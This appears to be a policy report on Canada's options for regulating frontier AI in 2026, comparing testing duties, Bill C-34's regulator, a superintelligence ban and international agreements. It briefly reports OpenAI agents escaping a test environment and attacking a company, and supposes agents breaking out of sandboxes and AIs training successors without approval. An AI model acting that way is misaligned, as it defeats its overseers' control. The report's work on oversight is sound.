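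Meta could remove news and keep selling advertisements to the same Canadians, but an AI company that withdrew its chatbot would lose its Canadian customers. If OpenAI had 300,000 Canadian subscribers paying US$20 a month, leaving would cost it US$72 million a year, not counting business customers. Testing would probably cost far less, especially for a company that already does most of it for California. Meta also had reason to fear that other countries would copy Canada's news law, whereas on AI testing Canada would be copying an existing American law.

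Laws that interfere with the product itself are more likely to drive companies away. The messaging service Signal may leave Canada over Bill C-22, a possibility Geist (2026) discussed in a November podcast. The government bill concerns police access to data and could affect encryption. A testing law that required a company to weaken its security could also lead it to leave.

Companies could also delay new models in Canada instead of leaving. Google launched its Bard chatbot in about 180 countries in May 2023 but did not offer it in Canada until February 2024, even though Canada had no AI safety law. A similar delay now would hurt Canadian businesses more, because they use AI much more in their work. It could also leave Canadian security agencies without the latest tools for finding weaknesses in their own systems.

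Canada could lose access to US AI models even if it passed no AI law. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and the company switched them off for everyone, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Canadians could use Fable again by 2 July (Riehl, 2026, *Canadians can once again access Anthropic’s Fable after US lifts ban*), but the more powerful Mythos remained limited to organisations that the US government had approved. In *Why Being Locked Out of Frontier AI is The Sovereignty Threat*, Geist (2026) calls on Canada to seek legal assurances of access in the trade talks.

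If a company withdrew a dangerous model from Canada, Canadians would be safer from some harms, such as a chatbot encouraging a user's suicide. They would still be exposed to a virus or cyberattack that someone prepared with the same model in another country.

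## The case for starting with an international agreement

If a laboratory in California or China built a superintelligence that nobody could control, Canadians would be in danger whether or not they could buy it. A Canadian testing duty could not have stopped the work. Some parliamentarians therefore want Canada to begin with a treaty that bans superintelligence everywhere. The government also wants international cooperation, but on much looser terms. It has proposed a global board to coordinate AI policy and signed an unenforceable declaration.

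### The ControlAI statement

ControlAI, a non-profit that lobbies lawmakers in several countries, launched its Canadian campaign in early June 2026, days before the government published its AI strategy. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* defines superintelligent systems as ones that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". The statement accepts that many AI systems are benign, but cites warnings from Nobel laureates and the heads of AI companies that AI poses an extinction risk on par with nuclear war. It asks Canada to treat superintelligence as a national security priority and negotiate an international "trust but verify" regime to prohibit its development.

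More than 30 MPs and senators backed the statement at its launch, according to the AI Governance Tracker's *Cross-party MPs and senators back ControlAI campaign to prohibit superintelligent AI*, which names these supporters:

| Group | Supporters |
|---|---|
| Liberal MPs | Judy Sgro, Jonathan Wilkinson, Steven Guilbeault |
| Conservative MPs | William Stevenson, Joël Godin, Cathay Wagantall, Arnold Viersen |
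| Bloc Québécois MPs | Martin Champoux, on behalf of all the party's MPs |
| Independent MP | Simon-Pierre Savard-Tremblay |
| Senators | Colin Deacon, Tony Loffreda, Kim Pate, Paulette Senior, Judy White, Jim Quinn, Mary Jane McCallum |

The Bloc's MPs, about 22 of them, make up most of the total. The three Liberals are all former cabinet ministers, but they are a tiny share of the governing party's MPs, and only the Liberal cabinet can open negotiations. The list includes no New Democrats or Greens.

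By its own count, ControlAI briefed more than 120 MPs and senators, over a quarter of Parliament, in just over nine months. In the *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026), the group also takes credit for the hearings at which Max Tegmark, Anthony Aguirre and David Krueger testified. If that is right, a campaign group with a firm view on how to respond to extinction risk helped to arrange much of Parliament's evidence on the subject.

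Ronald Reagan often quoted the Russian proverb "trust but verify" during arms talks with the Soviet Union, and the missile treaty the two countries signed in 1987 let each side inspect the other's bases. The ControlAI statement doesn't explain what the equivalent would be for AI. Connor Leahy, an adviser to ControlAI, and Gabriel Alfour, who helped found it, gave a partial answer in December 2025 to MPs on the Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics. They said countries should ban superintelligence outright and monitor its "precursors", much as they do with nuclear and chemical materials. The precursors they named include large data centres, hacking ability and AI that can improve AI without human oversight.

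Inspectors would mostly have to monitor hardware. Each country could declare its large data centres and the number of AI chips in them, and inspectors could compare these declarations with chip makers' sales records, electricity use and satellite images. They would also need to visit the sites and read the computing logs to check whether the chips were training a new model or answering customers' questions. Employees would need a safe way to report secret projects, and the countries would have to agree in advance on a penalty for cheating.

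### What Parliament can do about a treaty

Cabinet negotiates, signs and ratifies Canada's treaties without needing Parliament's consent. Since 2008, governments have had a policy of tabling each treaty in the House for 21 sitting days before ratifying it, but a vote in that time would not bind the government. Parliament's power comes from the rule that a treaty doesn't change Canadian law by itself. If a treaty obliges Canada to punish someone or admit foreign inspectors, Parliament usually has to pass an Act first.

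The easiest step is a motion calling on the government to start negotiations. It would only express an opinion, but support from several parties would make it awkward for ministers to call the idea fringe.

Once a treaty exists, Parliament can pass an Act to implement it. The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1995, for example, bans the weapons in Canada and lets international inspectors visit Canadian sites. A superintelligence treaty would need a similar Act, under which inspectors would visit data centres instead of chemical plants.

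Parliament could also pass a conditional law, which takes effect only when other countries act. This would answer the complaint that Canada would be restricting itself while other countries moved ahead. But a conditional law may never take effect. In 1998 Parliament passed an Act to implement the treaty banning nuclear test explosions. The treaty cannot take effect until 44 named countries ratify it, and several, including the United States and China, have not. The Canadian Act is still not in force, and parliamentarians have repeatedly had to vote to exempt it from the rule that repeals legislation not brought into force within ten years.

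A conditional AI law would therefore need a precise trigger. If it took effect "when other countries adopt similar measures", a minister could decide that they never had. A better trigger would be the day a treaty takes effect for a short list of countries, including the United States and China. Parliament could also make some duties unconditional, such as registering large data centres, so that Canada was ready to join the treaty.

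### A ban within Canada

Leahy also asked MPs to prevent the development of superintelligence in Canada. A ban would fall within the federal criminal law power, and a private member's bill could probably include it without a royal recommendation.

The hard part would be defining which AI systems a bill covers. The British bill that ControlAI drafted and Alex Sobel introduced covers AI that can seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the human authorities, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). This describes the danger well, but a developer might not know that its system met the definition until it was too late. In the United States, the ban proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar carries up to 20 years in prison, according to Global News' *AI 'superintelligence'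 ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*. Courts would expect an offence with that penalty to be defined very clearly. A Canadian bill could instead prohibit specific conduct, such as letting an AI system design and train its successor without human approval.

A ban would put little burden on Canada today, but it would also achieve little directly, because no company is known to be building superintelligence here. It could matter later if a foreign developer wanted to use Canadian data centres to escape stricter rules in its own country.

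### The technology stability board

Mark Carney instead wants a "technology stability board" set up "along the lines of the Financial Stability Board", CityNews reported in September. Carney chaired that body from 2011 to 2018. The G20 created it in April 2009, after the financial crisis, and it brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators, according to Euromoney's *Carney aims to make FSB more than just a talking shop*. It monitors the financial system and makes recommendations that are not legally binding on its members.

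These recommendations can still be effective. Every year the Financial Stability Board lists the banks whose failure would endanger the world economy, and national regulators make those banks hold extra capital. OSFI does this for Royal Bank and TD. A technology board could similarly list the most dangerous models and recommend how to test them, but Canada has no equivalent of OSFI to apply the recommendations to developers. Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board, warned the G20 in August that many countries lack systems for managing the deployment of advanced AI, according to Reuters' *AI-driven cyber risk is top concern for global financial stability*.

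Carney's concern also differs from ControlAI's. After the American order that shut down Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, he compared dependence on a few powerful models to the links between banks that spread the 2008 financial crisis (The Next Web's *Canada's Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis*). A board designed for that problem might try to keep models running safely, whereas ControlAI wants to prevent certain models from being built.

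On 22 September Carney went somewhat further by signing a statement by 20 countries at the United Nations. It proposed exploring an institution that could "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed" (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). The verification and thresholds resemble what ControlAI wants, but the statement only asks countries to explore the idea. Global News reported that on 3 December Evan Solomon said the board had become more urgent, but did not directly answer reporters who asked whether it was confirmed or still theoretical.

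### The Paris declaration

On 9 November 2026 Canada joined the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a declaration that President Emmanuel Macron of France had organised. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* lists six countries behind it (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) gives the fullest account of the promises:

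- Developers will disclose their models' known capabilities, limitations and risks, make it easier for qualified independent experts to evaluate them, and build in ways to shut them down.
- Governments will set up confidential channels for whistleblowers and clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including damage across borders.
- Governments, developers and researchers will work on a common framework for evaluations, which will cover cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control.
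- Signatories will publish non-sensitive results in a standard format in one public repository, and improve early warnings and reports of serious incidents.

A public repository of comparable results would be useful, especially to a small institute like CAISI. But the declaration is not binding, and the French announcement gave no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The declaration does not prohibit superintelligence or set a level of risk at which a company must stop. The governments of the United States and China did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta.

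Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a technology law centre at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the declaration's text but that it would never work without regulators to follow up. He said anyone who wanted to know how well voluntary standards worked could "go talk to the families in Tumbler Ridge". Canada could make part of the declaration binding at home. Bill C-34 would let employees of chatbot companies complain confidentially to a commission, but Parliament would have to extend that protection to staff who work on unreleased models. Parliament would probably also need to legislate on liability.

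### Whether Canada has leverage

Carney has said that Canada, the United States, China and France are at the forefront of AI development, according to Yeni Şafak's *Carney urges major AI powers to ensure 'safe, effective' tech*. This is generous to Canada, whose main model developer is much smaller than its American rivals. Canada also does not make the most advanced chips, and its government, which faces American tariffs, has little to threaten Washington with.

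The best precedent for starting with an international agreement is the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited other countries to come back to Ottawa within 14 months to sign a ban, and 122 of them did. The United States, Russia and China stayed out, but the treaty still saved lives, because most members stopped laying mines and destroyed any stocks they had. A superintelligence treaty without the United States and China would achieve far less, since a single uncontrolled system could endanger everyone. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided in 2025 to leave the mine ban because they felt threatened by Russia.

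Leahy preferred the example of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which every country eventually joined. The comparison is hopeful but imperfect, because chemical companies could sell substitutes for the banned products, while nobody has a substitute for superintelligence that would satisfy the companies and governments hoping to build it. Ordinary AI might still deliver many of the same benefits.

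Canada would have more influence as part of a group. The Netherlands, which also signed the Paris declaration, is home to ASML, the only company that sells the machines needed to print the most advanced chips. A coalition that included the Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan could make it very hard to build a large new data centre in secret. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, also identifies a role for states that can build consensus between the major powers. Canada can offer well-known scientists, a prime minister who has run a similar body and a working partnership with Britain's AI Security Institute.

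Countries could also gain influence by building frontier AI together. In a November 2025 policy note, Yoshua Bengio and researchers from several European institutions urged countries to pool computing power, data and talent, according to the Paris Peace Forum (2025). This would give the participating countries something to bargain with, but it could also add another competitor to the AI race unless they agreed on strict limits.

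### Whether a domestic law would help

A witness told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics that acting at home would let Canada "negotiate from a position of strength". This is probably right, mainly for practical reasons. It would be hard for Canada to ask other countries to open their data centres to inspectors while it has no law for inspecting its own. Officials who had supervised tests would also know which promises a company could keep and which ones an inspector could check.

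The fear that domestic law could distract from diplomacy has some basis too. When reporters asked Solomon in September whether Canada was leading on international oversight, he pointed to domestic legislation, including the proposed chatbot rules, which would do almost nothing about superintelligence. But ministers can use talk of a global board to put off a testing law. Negotiating treaties and amending bills mostly occupy different people, so Canada can work on both at once.

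In Britain, supporters of a superintelligence ban are seeking a domestic law and an international agreement at the same time. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back Sobel's bill and to use the country's G20 presidency in 2027 to pursue an international agreement (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government rejected the bill.

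### Objections to a ban

Some opponents don't believe in the danger. Donald Trump calls the idea that AI will take over a "hoax", and Aidan Gomez of Cohere dismisses numerical estimates of extinction risk. Gomez is right that nobody can calculate the odds, but governments plan for nuclear war without knowing its probability. OpenAI's agents have already escaped a test environment and attacked another company, which is evidence that developers can lose control of AI, though not that the result would be extinction. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026), by ControlAI's founder, argues against waiting for "another warning shot".

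A more careful sceptic might concede that there is a small risk and still think a ban would do more harm than good. Banning something that will never exist harms no one, but monitoring its precursors would affect ordinary data centres and research from the first day. If superintelligence were both possible and controllable, a ban would also delay any cures and inventions it could produce. These objections are stronger the more a treaty restricts precursors.

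The Conservative MP Gabriel Hardy worried that Canada would fall behind if it stopped and others did not. Alfour replied that stopping would not hurt Canada, because no country could control a superintelligence, even the one that built it. His answer depends entirely on that premise, because a government that expected to keep control would see a decisive advantage and might race for it. Much of the diplomacy would therefore consist of persuading Washington and Beijing that they could not keep control.

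Countries could also cheat. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous weapons program after joining it. Large AI projects are easier to find than a biological laboratory because they need many chips and a lot of electricity, but this advantage may not last. If a dangerous training run needs 100,000 chips today and better methods halve that number every year, it would need about 3,100 in five years, and inspectors would have to watch many more buildings. A ban enforced through hardware might therefore provide safety for years, but probably not permanently.

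Those years would be valuable if researchers used them to learn how to control more capable systems. Countries would still need a way to punish violators. Members of the Montreal Protocol restricted trade in the banned chemicals with countries that stayed outside it. The equivalent for AI would be to cut off a violator's chip supply, which Canada could support but not do alone.

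## Which instrument first: the arguments and the timetable

An MP who wants Canadian law to make AI companies test their systems before 2028 should probably try to amend Bill C-34 first. A separate testing bill is unlikely to take effect before late 2028, which is also when officials expect C-34's commission to be working. Some of the government's advisers want a better understanding of the risks before anyone writes rules, while others want a regulator that can start work and settle the rules later.

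### The instruments side by side

November's federal budget gave the first official cost figure for a Canadian regulator with power over AI companies. It set aside $176.3 million over five years for the commission that C-34 and C-36 would create, according to BetaKit's *Ottawa earmarks $176 million to establish online super regulator*. The Parliamentary Budget Officer had estimated $201 million for the bodies proposed in the earlier online harms bill, and those bodies would not also have enforced privacy law. Unless the new commission inherits part of the Privacy Commissioner's budget, it will have less money than that estimate to do more work.

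| | Committee study | Research and voluntary testing | Testing duty | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can start it | A majority of a Commons committee, or the Senate | A minister | Any MP or senator, by bill or amendment | A minister, because it needs public money |
| Time to first effect | 8½ months for the Senate's interim report on AI | 7 months for CAISI | About 6 months inside C-34, or 21 in its own bill, at best | About 30 months for C-34's commission |
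| Public cost | Mostly staff time and travel | $102 million for CAISI since 2024 | Little, because companies pay for the tests | $176.3 million over five years |
| What it reveals | What witnesses say, and papers held in Ottawa | What companies agree to show | The results of the tests that the law lists | Whatever inspectors have the power to demand |
| Does it bind companies? | No | No | Yes, if someone notices a breach | Yes, if the law also gives it duties to enforce |
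| How easily undone | A minister can ignore the report | A minister can end it without asking Parliament | Only by another Act, unless cabinet never brings it into force | Only by another Act, but a small budget can cripple it |

### How long things take

| Measure | Start | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign interference offences | Bill introduced 6 May 2024 | In force 19 August 2024 | 3½ months |
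| CAISI | Budget of 16 April 2024 | Launched 12 November 2024 | 7 months |
| Senate social affairs study of AI | Motion of 2 October 2025 | Interim report 18 June 2026 | 8½ months |
| Bill C-225 (Criminal Code) | Introduced 18 September 2025 | Royal assent 17 June 2026 | 9 months |
| Foreign influence registry | Bill introduced 6 May 2024 | Opened 4 August 2026 | 27 months |
| C-34's commission | Bill introduced 10 June 2026 | Working around December 2028, by officials' estimate | 30 months |
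| AIDA | Introduced 16 June 2022 | Died 6 January 2025 | 31 months, with no result |
| OSFI's guideline on model risk | Draft published 20 November 2023 | In force 1 May 2027 | 41 months |

CAISI was set up quickly because it needed no Act. The foreign interference offences took effect quickly because existing police and prosecutors could enforce them. OSFI needed neither a bill nor a new office, but it gave banks and insurers a long time to prepare.

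Suppose an MP introduced the five-clause testing bill on 1 February 2027. If it moved as fast as C-225, which was first in the queue for debate, it would receive royal assent around the end of October 2027, and its one-year notice period would run until the end of October 2028. If MPs added a testing requirement to C-34 instead, the requirement could become law with the rest of that bill in about June 2027, though cabinet would still have to bring it into force.

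C-34 has its own timing problem because some of its rules could exist for ten months or more before the commission is working. Officials said the regulations could be ready six to eight months after royal assent and the commission within 18 months (BetaKit's *Ottawa introduces bill to ban social media for kids under 16*). Marc Miller, the minister responsible, wants to move quickly but could not give a date when The Canadian Press asked him in October (Global News' *Miller says government moving quickly but no timeline for new digital regulator*).

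### The law that passed in 45 days

The Countering Foreign Interference Act is the best recent example of Parliament passing a law quickly. Dominic LeBlanc, then public safety minister, introduced it as Bill C-70 on 6 May 2024. MPs approved it in principle on 29 May, and a committee returned it with amendments on 11 June, according to the Parliament of Canada's *An Act respecting countering foreign interference* (2024). The Commons passed it on 13 June, the Senate followed on 19 June, and it received royal assent on 20 June.

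Much of the preparation had happened before May. Reports of Chinese interference in Canadian elections had troubled the government since November 2022. Officials had consulted the public in March 2023 on a registry of foreign agents, and that November on new crimes and intelligence powers. A public inquiry published its first findings three days before LeBlanc introduced the bill.

All parties also wanted the law in place before the next election. The Conservatives offered to speed it up, which required unanimous consent. The NDP at first refused because it wanted MPs to hear from experts, but it then proposed a short timetable that the House accepted. The committee considered the bill on six days. Civil liberties groups complained that this was too little time for a law that expanded the intelligence service's powers.

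Leaving the most complicated part, a registry, until later probably helped the bill. People who try to influence Canadian politics on behalf of a foreign state would have to register, and a new commissioner would enforce the rules. The department expected to need a year to set this up, according to a summary published by the Foreign Interference Commission, the public inquiry. The changes to the intelligence service's powers took effect at once and the new offences after 60 days, but cabinet would choose the registry's starting date, according to the Government of Canada's *Legislation to counter foreign interference receives Royal Assent* (2024).

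The foreign influence registry took more than two years to set up. The government named its proposed commissioner only on 13 March 2026 (Government of Canada, *Minister Anandasangaree names proposed Foreign Influence Transparency Commissioner*, 2026). Cabinet made the regulations on 22 June (Canada Gazette, *Foreign Influence Transparency and Accountability Regulations*, 2026), and the registry opened on 4 August, 775 days after royal assent. CTV News' *Long-delayed foreign influence registry coming in August* describes the summer break, weeks of deadlock in the House and Justin Trudeau's resignation. It adds that Mark Carney drew criticism for seeking better relations with China and India when he had yet to set up the registry.

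If C-34 passed in June 2027 and its commission overran its estimate in the same proportion as the registry, the commission would be ready around August 2030, after the next federal election. One delayed registry is weak evidence for a forecast, and this time the government has already budgeted for the new body. But the Canadian Medical Association is also worried about delay. Its head, Alex Munter, said that "eighteen months in Ottawa is like three years", which implies a similar overrun.

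An AI bill would lack some of C-70's advantages. Politicians were themselves targets of foreign interference, and no large industry stood to lose from C-70, whereas AI developers can hire lobbyists and appeal to Washington. A narrow duty to report threats to life would have the best chance of being treated like C-70, because every MP knows what happened in Tumbler Ridge. A frontier testing law would need more explanation.

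### Who wants to start where

Evan Solomon, the AI minister, thought in June that the government had already introduced the right laws. *Solomon says new laws will address Canada's AI trust deficit* (Osman, 2026) quotes him as "extremely confident" that four bills would protect children, personal information and privacy. Two are C-34 and C-36, and the others deal with deepfakes in elections and sexual deepfakes shared without consent. Solomon may be right about the problems he named, but he did not mention weapons or loss of control. Carney promised in September that Parliament would address AI safety this session, which suggests that the government no longer thinks those bills are enough.

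University of Ottawa law professor Florian Martin-Bariteau asked in response to Solomon, "We have a good foundation, but can we build the house?" He pointed out that nobody could enforce the rules until the regulator existed, and that the federal government had not explained how it would regulate AI tools themselves.

Members of Solomon's task force gave him conflicting advice in memos they submitted in late 2025. Daniel Debow, who chairs the policy group Build Canada, wanted no new regulations because they could discourage businesses from using AI. If Ottawa had to regulate, he said, it should have "clear and lightweight" rules ready within six months. Joelle Pineau of Cohere came closest to putting research first. Besides her list of risks, she wanted guidelines for evaluating them and a federal unit to help departments write rules for their own sectors. Her approach is a sensible way to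 learn what to measure, though Cohere would also benefit if regulation started slowly.

Other members wanted to begin with specific duties. Shelly Bruce, the former spy chief, would require developers to report "critical incidents and near-misses", according to Hemmadi. A near miss might be staff stopping an AI agent just before it broke out of a test environment. Cari Covent, a former Canadian Tire executive, wanted a national system to investigate accidents as well, including self-driving car crashes. Doyin Adeyemi, a student at the University of Toronto, would ban some uses of AI, such as judging guilt, and create a commission to enforce the bans.

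Taylor Owen of McGill University argued for a regulator first. His *Final Report to the AI Strategy Task Force* recommends reviving the online harms and privacy bills from the last Parliament, with AI platforms added, and giving a digital safety commission the power to audit algorithms and issue penalties. Owen accepts that Canada may eventually need a separate AI law. In the meantime, the commission would provide some accountability and give the government time to consult on what should come next. C-34 and C-36 follow much of this plan.

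Some civil society groups rejected the consultation on the AI strategy. They argued in an open letter that industry dominated it, and some of them started their own "people's consultation."

### Planning for faster AI

Wyatt Tessari L'Allié of AI Governance and Safety Canada has a different order again. On 26 January 2026 he presented his group's four-part plan to the Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics:

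1. Make advanced AI a cabinet-level priority and reorganise other work around it, as governments did for COVID-19 in 2020.
2. Lead global talks and prepare a treaty that the United States and China might sign in a crisis.
3. Make Canada more resilient, for instance by defending critical infrastructure against cyberattacks and supporting workers who lose their jobs.
4. Hold public hearings across the country on what people want from AI.

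A testing law is not one of the four. Tessari L'Allié told MPs to plan ahead instead of concentrating on regulation, because AI will have changed by the time a law passes. But he thought giving existing regulators more money could protect people sooner. The Conservative MP Michael Barrett asked how Canada could avoid making policy out of fear, and suggested it might first have to deal with the harms people already face, such as deepfakes and chatbots that encourage suicide.

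The Privy Council Office, the department that serves the prime minister and cabinet, has looked at the more extreme possibilities. In March 2025 it held a workshop in Ottawa with the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank, for about 30 security officials, researchers and people from industry. The report, Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios*, describes five possible situations in 2030, each with a suggested response:

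| Situation in 2030 | Suggested response |
|---|---|
| AI has stalled near its current level | Promote its use and strengthen cyber defences |
| AI is far more capable, and people can mostly control it | Manage disruption and coordinate regulation |
| Two or more controllable superintelligences compete | Cooperate internationally to reduce the risk of war |
| One controllable superintelligence exists | Cooperate internationally so that it serves humanity |
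| At least one superintelligence is beyond human control | Cooperate internationally to prevent such systems |

Regulation is the main response in only one of the five situations. This supports Tessari L'Allié's emphasis on diplomacy, although a testing law could still give early evidence of which one is approaching.

The timetable is a problem for anyone who wants to proceed one step at a time. In a February 2026 report, which is not government policy, Cass-Beggs and da Mota warn that human-level AI or superintelligence could be as little as one or two years away. Two years from the report's publication would be ten months before C-34's commission is due to be working. Cass-Beggs and da Mota treat these short timelines as a possibility to prepare for, and recommend raising awareness, studying the problem and developing policy "in parallel".

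Yoshua Bengio also wants laws, treaties and research to advance together. He told the Standing Senate Committee on Social Affairs, Science and Technology that Canada should not wait for the United States or China to move first. The regulator he proposes could tell a company that a system was too dangerous to continue.

The main obstacle to doing everything together is probably committee time. If a large AI bill were sent to the heritage committee, members would have to divide their attention between it, age limits and hate speech.

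### Whether early rules lock in mistakes

Bergen, the former head of the Council of Canadian Innovators, warned that a long legislative process would create legal uncertainty while AI was changing quickly. A related fear is that Parliament will write a misunderstanding into law and take decades to correct it.

This happened with Canada's privacy law, PIPEDA, which Parliament passed in 2000 and still has not replaced. But its most lasting defect is that it is too weak. Waiting can also make a temporary arrangement permanent, and in June Solomon said he would keep the voluntary code. The government itself admits that voluntary action "has not kept pace" with online harms (Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act*).

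Legislators can avoid locking a mistake into law by leaving the details until later, and C-34 leaves many of them. Geist (2026), in *The Law to Be Named Later*, counts 50 issues that the digital safety part of the bill leaves open, 19 for cabinet and 31 for the commission. When asked in October what a platform would have to do to escape the age limit, Miller replied that the way to protect children was to have a regulator in place that could write the guidelines. Geist (2026), in *Regulator First, Rules Later*, calls this "a bug, not a feature". He has a point, because companies can't prepare for a rule, and MPs can't judge it, until they know what it is.

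An expiry date would be a better safeguard. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Parliament gave the authorities new powers to compel testimony and detain terrorism suspects, but made them expire after about five years. MPs voted against renewing the powers in 2007, and they lapsed until a later Parliament restored them in 2013. A testing duty could also expire unless Parliament renewed it. The law should guarantee a vote on renewal, or companies could get rid of the duty by delaying the debate.

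### Whether studies lead to laws or replace them

The foreign interference law suggests that investigating an issue first can speed up legislation. By the time MPs saw the bill, most of the arguments had already been aired in two consultations and an inquiry. AIDA was drafted with little consultation outside government and industry, and the arguments over it took place in committee instead.

But the inquiry had a minister with a bill ready and an election approaching. The ethics committee had neither when it recommended stronger powers for the privacy commissioner in 2018, and the commissioner still lacks those powers. Last year's public consultation on AI was about a strategy, so it produced a strategy and not a testing law.

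Bengio gave senators another reason not to wait for studies to finish. He said that research on how AI affects children takes months or years, and that politicians then take time to act on it. A year earlier, nobody had foreseen the current problems with emotional attachment to chatbots. He suggested that governments might have to be more protective than the evidence requires, but admitted that this is hard for a country that also wants AI's economic benefits.

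A study seems most likely to lead to a law when it answers a question that someone drafting a bill has already asked. A committee could spend years on the risks of AI in general, but it could decide in an afternoon how many days before release a developer should submit its test results.

### Whether companies obey a duty without a regulator

Britain has tried similar duties with and without an active enforcer. Under the Modern Slavery Act 2015, large companies must publish a yearly statement on slavery in their supply chains. No regulator checks these statements, and an official review estimated in 2019 that about 40 per cent of the companies covered were ignoring the duty entirely. In 2017 Britain began requiring employers with at least 250 staff to publish the difference between men's and women's pay. The existing equality regulator pursued employers that missed the April 2018 deadline,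 and by August every employer it had identified as covered had reported.

The pay duty was easier to enforce because employers entered their figures on a single government website. Under Canada's S-211, companies also file with the government, but nobody knows how many have failed to file. An AI testing duty might cover only half a dozen developers, so a missing report would be obvious even without a regulator, but a bad test would be much harder to spot.

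A regulator doesn't guarantee results either. Nine months after Britain's online safety duties for children took effect, its regulator, Ofcom, found no significant change in how much harmful content children saw. A member of the House of Lords cited this finding at a hearing in November (Communications and Digital Committee's *The Online Safety Act* (2026)). Notes for an earlier hearing of the Communications and Digital Committee mention criticism that Ofcom had been "slow" and "reactive". But nine months is a short trial, and without Ofcom's research Parliament might not have known the duties were having so little effect.

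Companies can also obey a rule in a way that defeats its purpose. Julie Inman Grant, Australia's online safety regulator, gave two examples from the country's introduction of a minimum age for social media. Before the law took effect, one platform asked underage users whether they were sure they weren't 16, and let about 130,000 of them through. Another gave users more than two dozen chances a day to pass an age test. An AI developer could also repeat a safety test until it got a good result, which is a reason to make companies report every run.

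Bengio also proposed using pressure from insurers, which needs no regulator. He said insurers were removing AI from their general policies, so companies would need separate cover. If the law made clear when a company was liable for harm from its AI, more companies would want that cover, and insurers would have a reason to check a company's safety tests before setting a price. This could work well for suicides and fraud, but would be much weaker for a catastrophe that cost more than any company or insurer could pay.

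### First and second moves

Suppose a Liberal backbencher is not on the heritage committee and drew 140th place in the lottery for private members' bills. She first writes an amendment to C-34's section on digital safety plans that would require companies to test whether their chatbots help users plan violence, including when users claim to be writing fiction, and to report the number of attempts and failures. She asks a Liberal on the committee to propose it and sends the text to Miller's office in early January, before the committee starts on amendments. Miller has said he is open to "reasonable" changes, according to Global News' *Liberals open to amending digital safety bill, minister says*. Her amendment should not need new money, because the commission would receive the plans anyway.

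Her second move is to introduce a separate bill on testing frontier models. The House might never debate it, but ministers and other MPs could borrow from it. If the committee rejects her amendment to C-34, she can also ask a senator to propose it when C-34 reaches the Senate. An opposition MP could do the same, but would need to persuade some Liberals first.

The chair of a committee that has finished its hearings on AI, as the industry committee has, would start by getting a short report out quickly, with draft clauses on testing attached. The government has 120 days to respond, and the House usually rises for the summer around 23 June, so the committee must present its report by about 23 February to get an answer before the summer break. The chair can't normally vote or propose motions, so another member needs to ask for the response.

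If the minister accepts the clauses, the chair next calls officials back in the autumn and asks for a date. If not, he looks for an MP near the top of the queue who will put the clauses in a bill. He could instead hold another ten meetings, but would probably hear many of the same witnesses again.

The AI minister has more choices and should learn from the foreign influence registry, which had no commissioner for two years. Before C-34 passes, he should first agree with Miller on a future chair for the bill's commission and start recruiting a small team with the budget money. Cabinet could then appoint the chair on the day of royal assent and bring the chatbot duties into force soon afterwards. In the meantime, he can tell CAISI to publish what it learned from OpenAI.

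His second step is a government bill on testing frontier models, with a royal recommendation so that the commission can enforce it. He sends the bill to committee before second reading, when MPs can still change its scope. If he introduces it in April 2027, Parliament takes nine months to pass it, and companies get six more months to prepare, the testing duty begins in July 2028. By then, a chair appointed in June 2027 would have had about a year to hire people who can judge the quality of tests.
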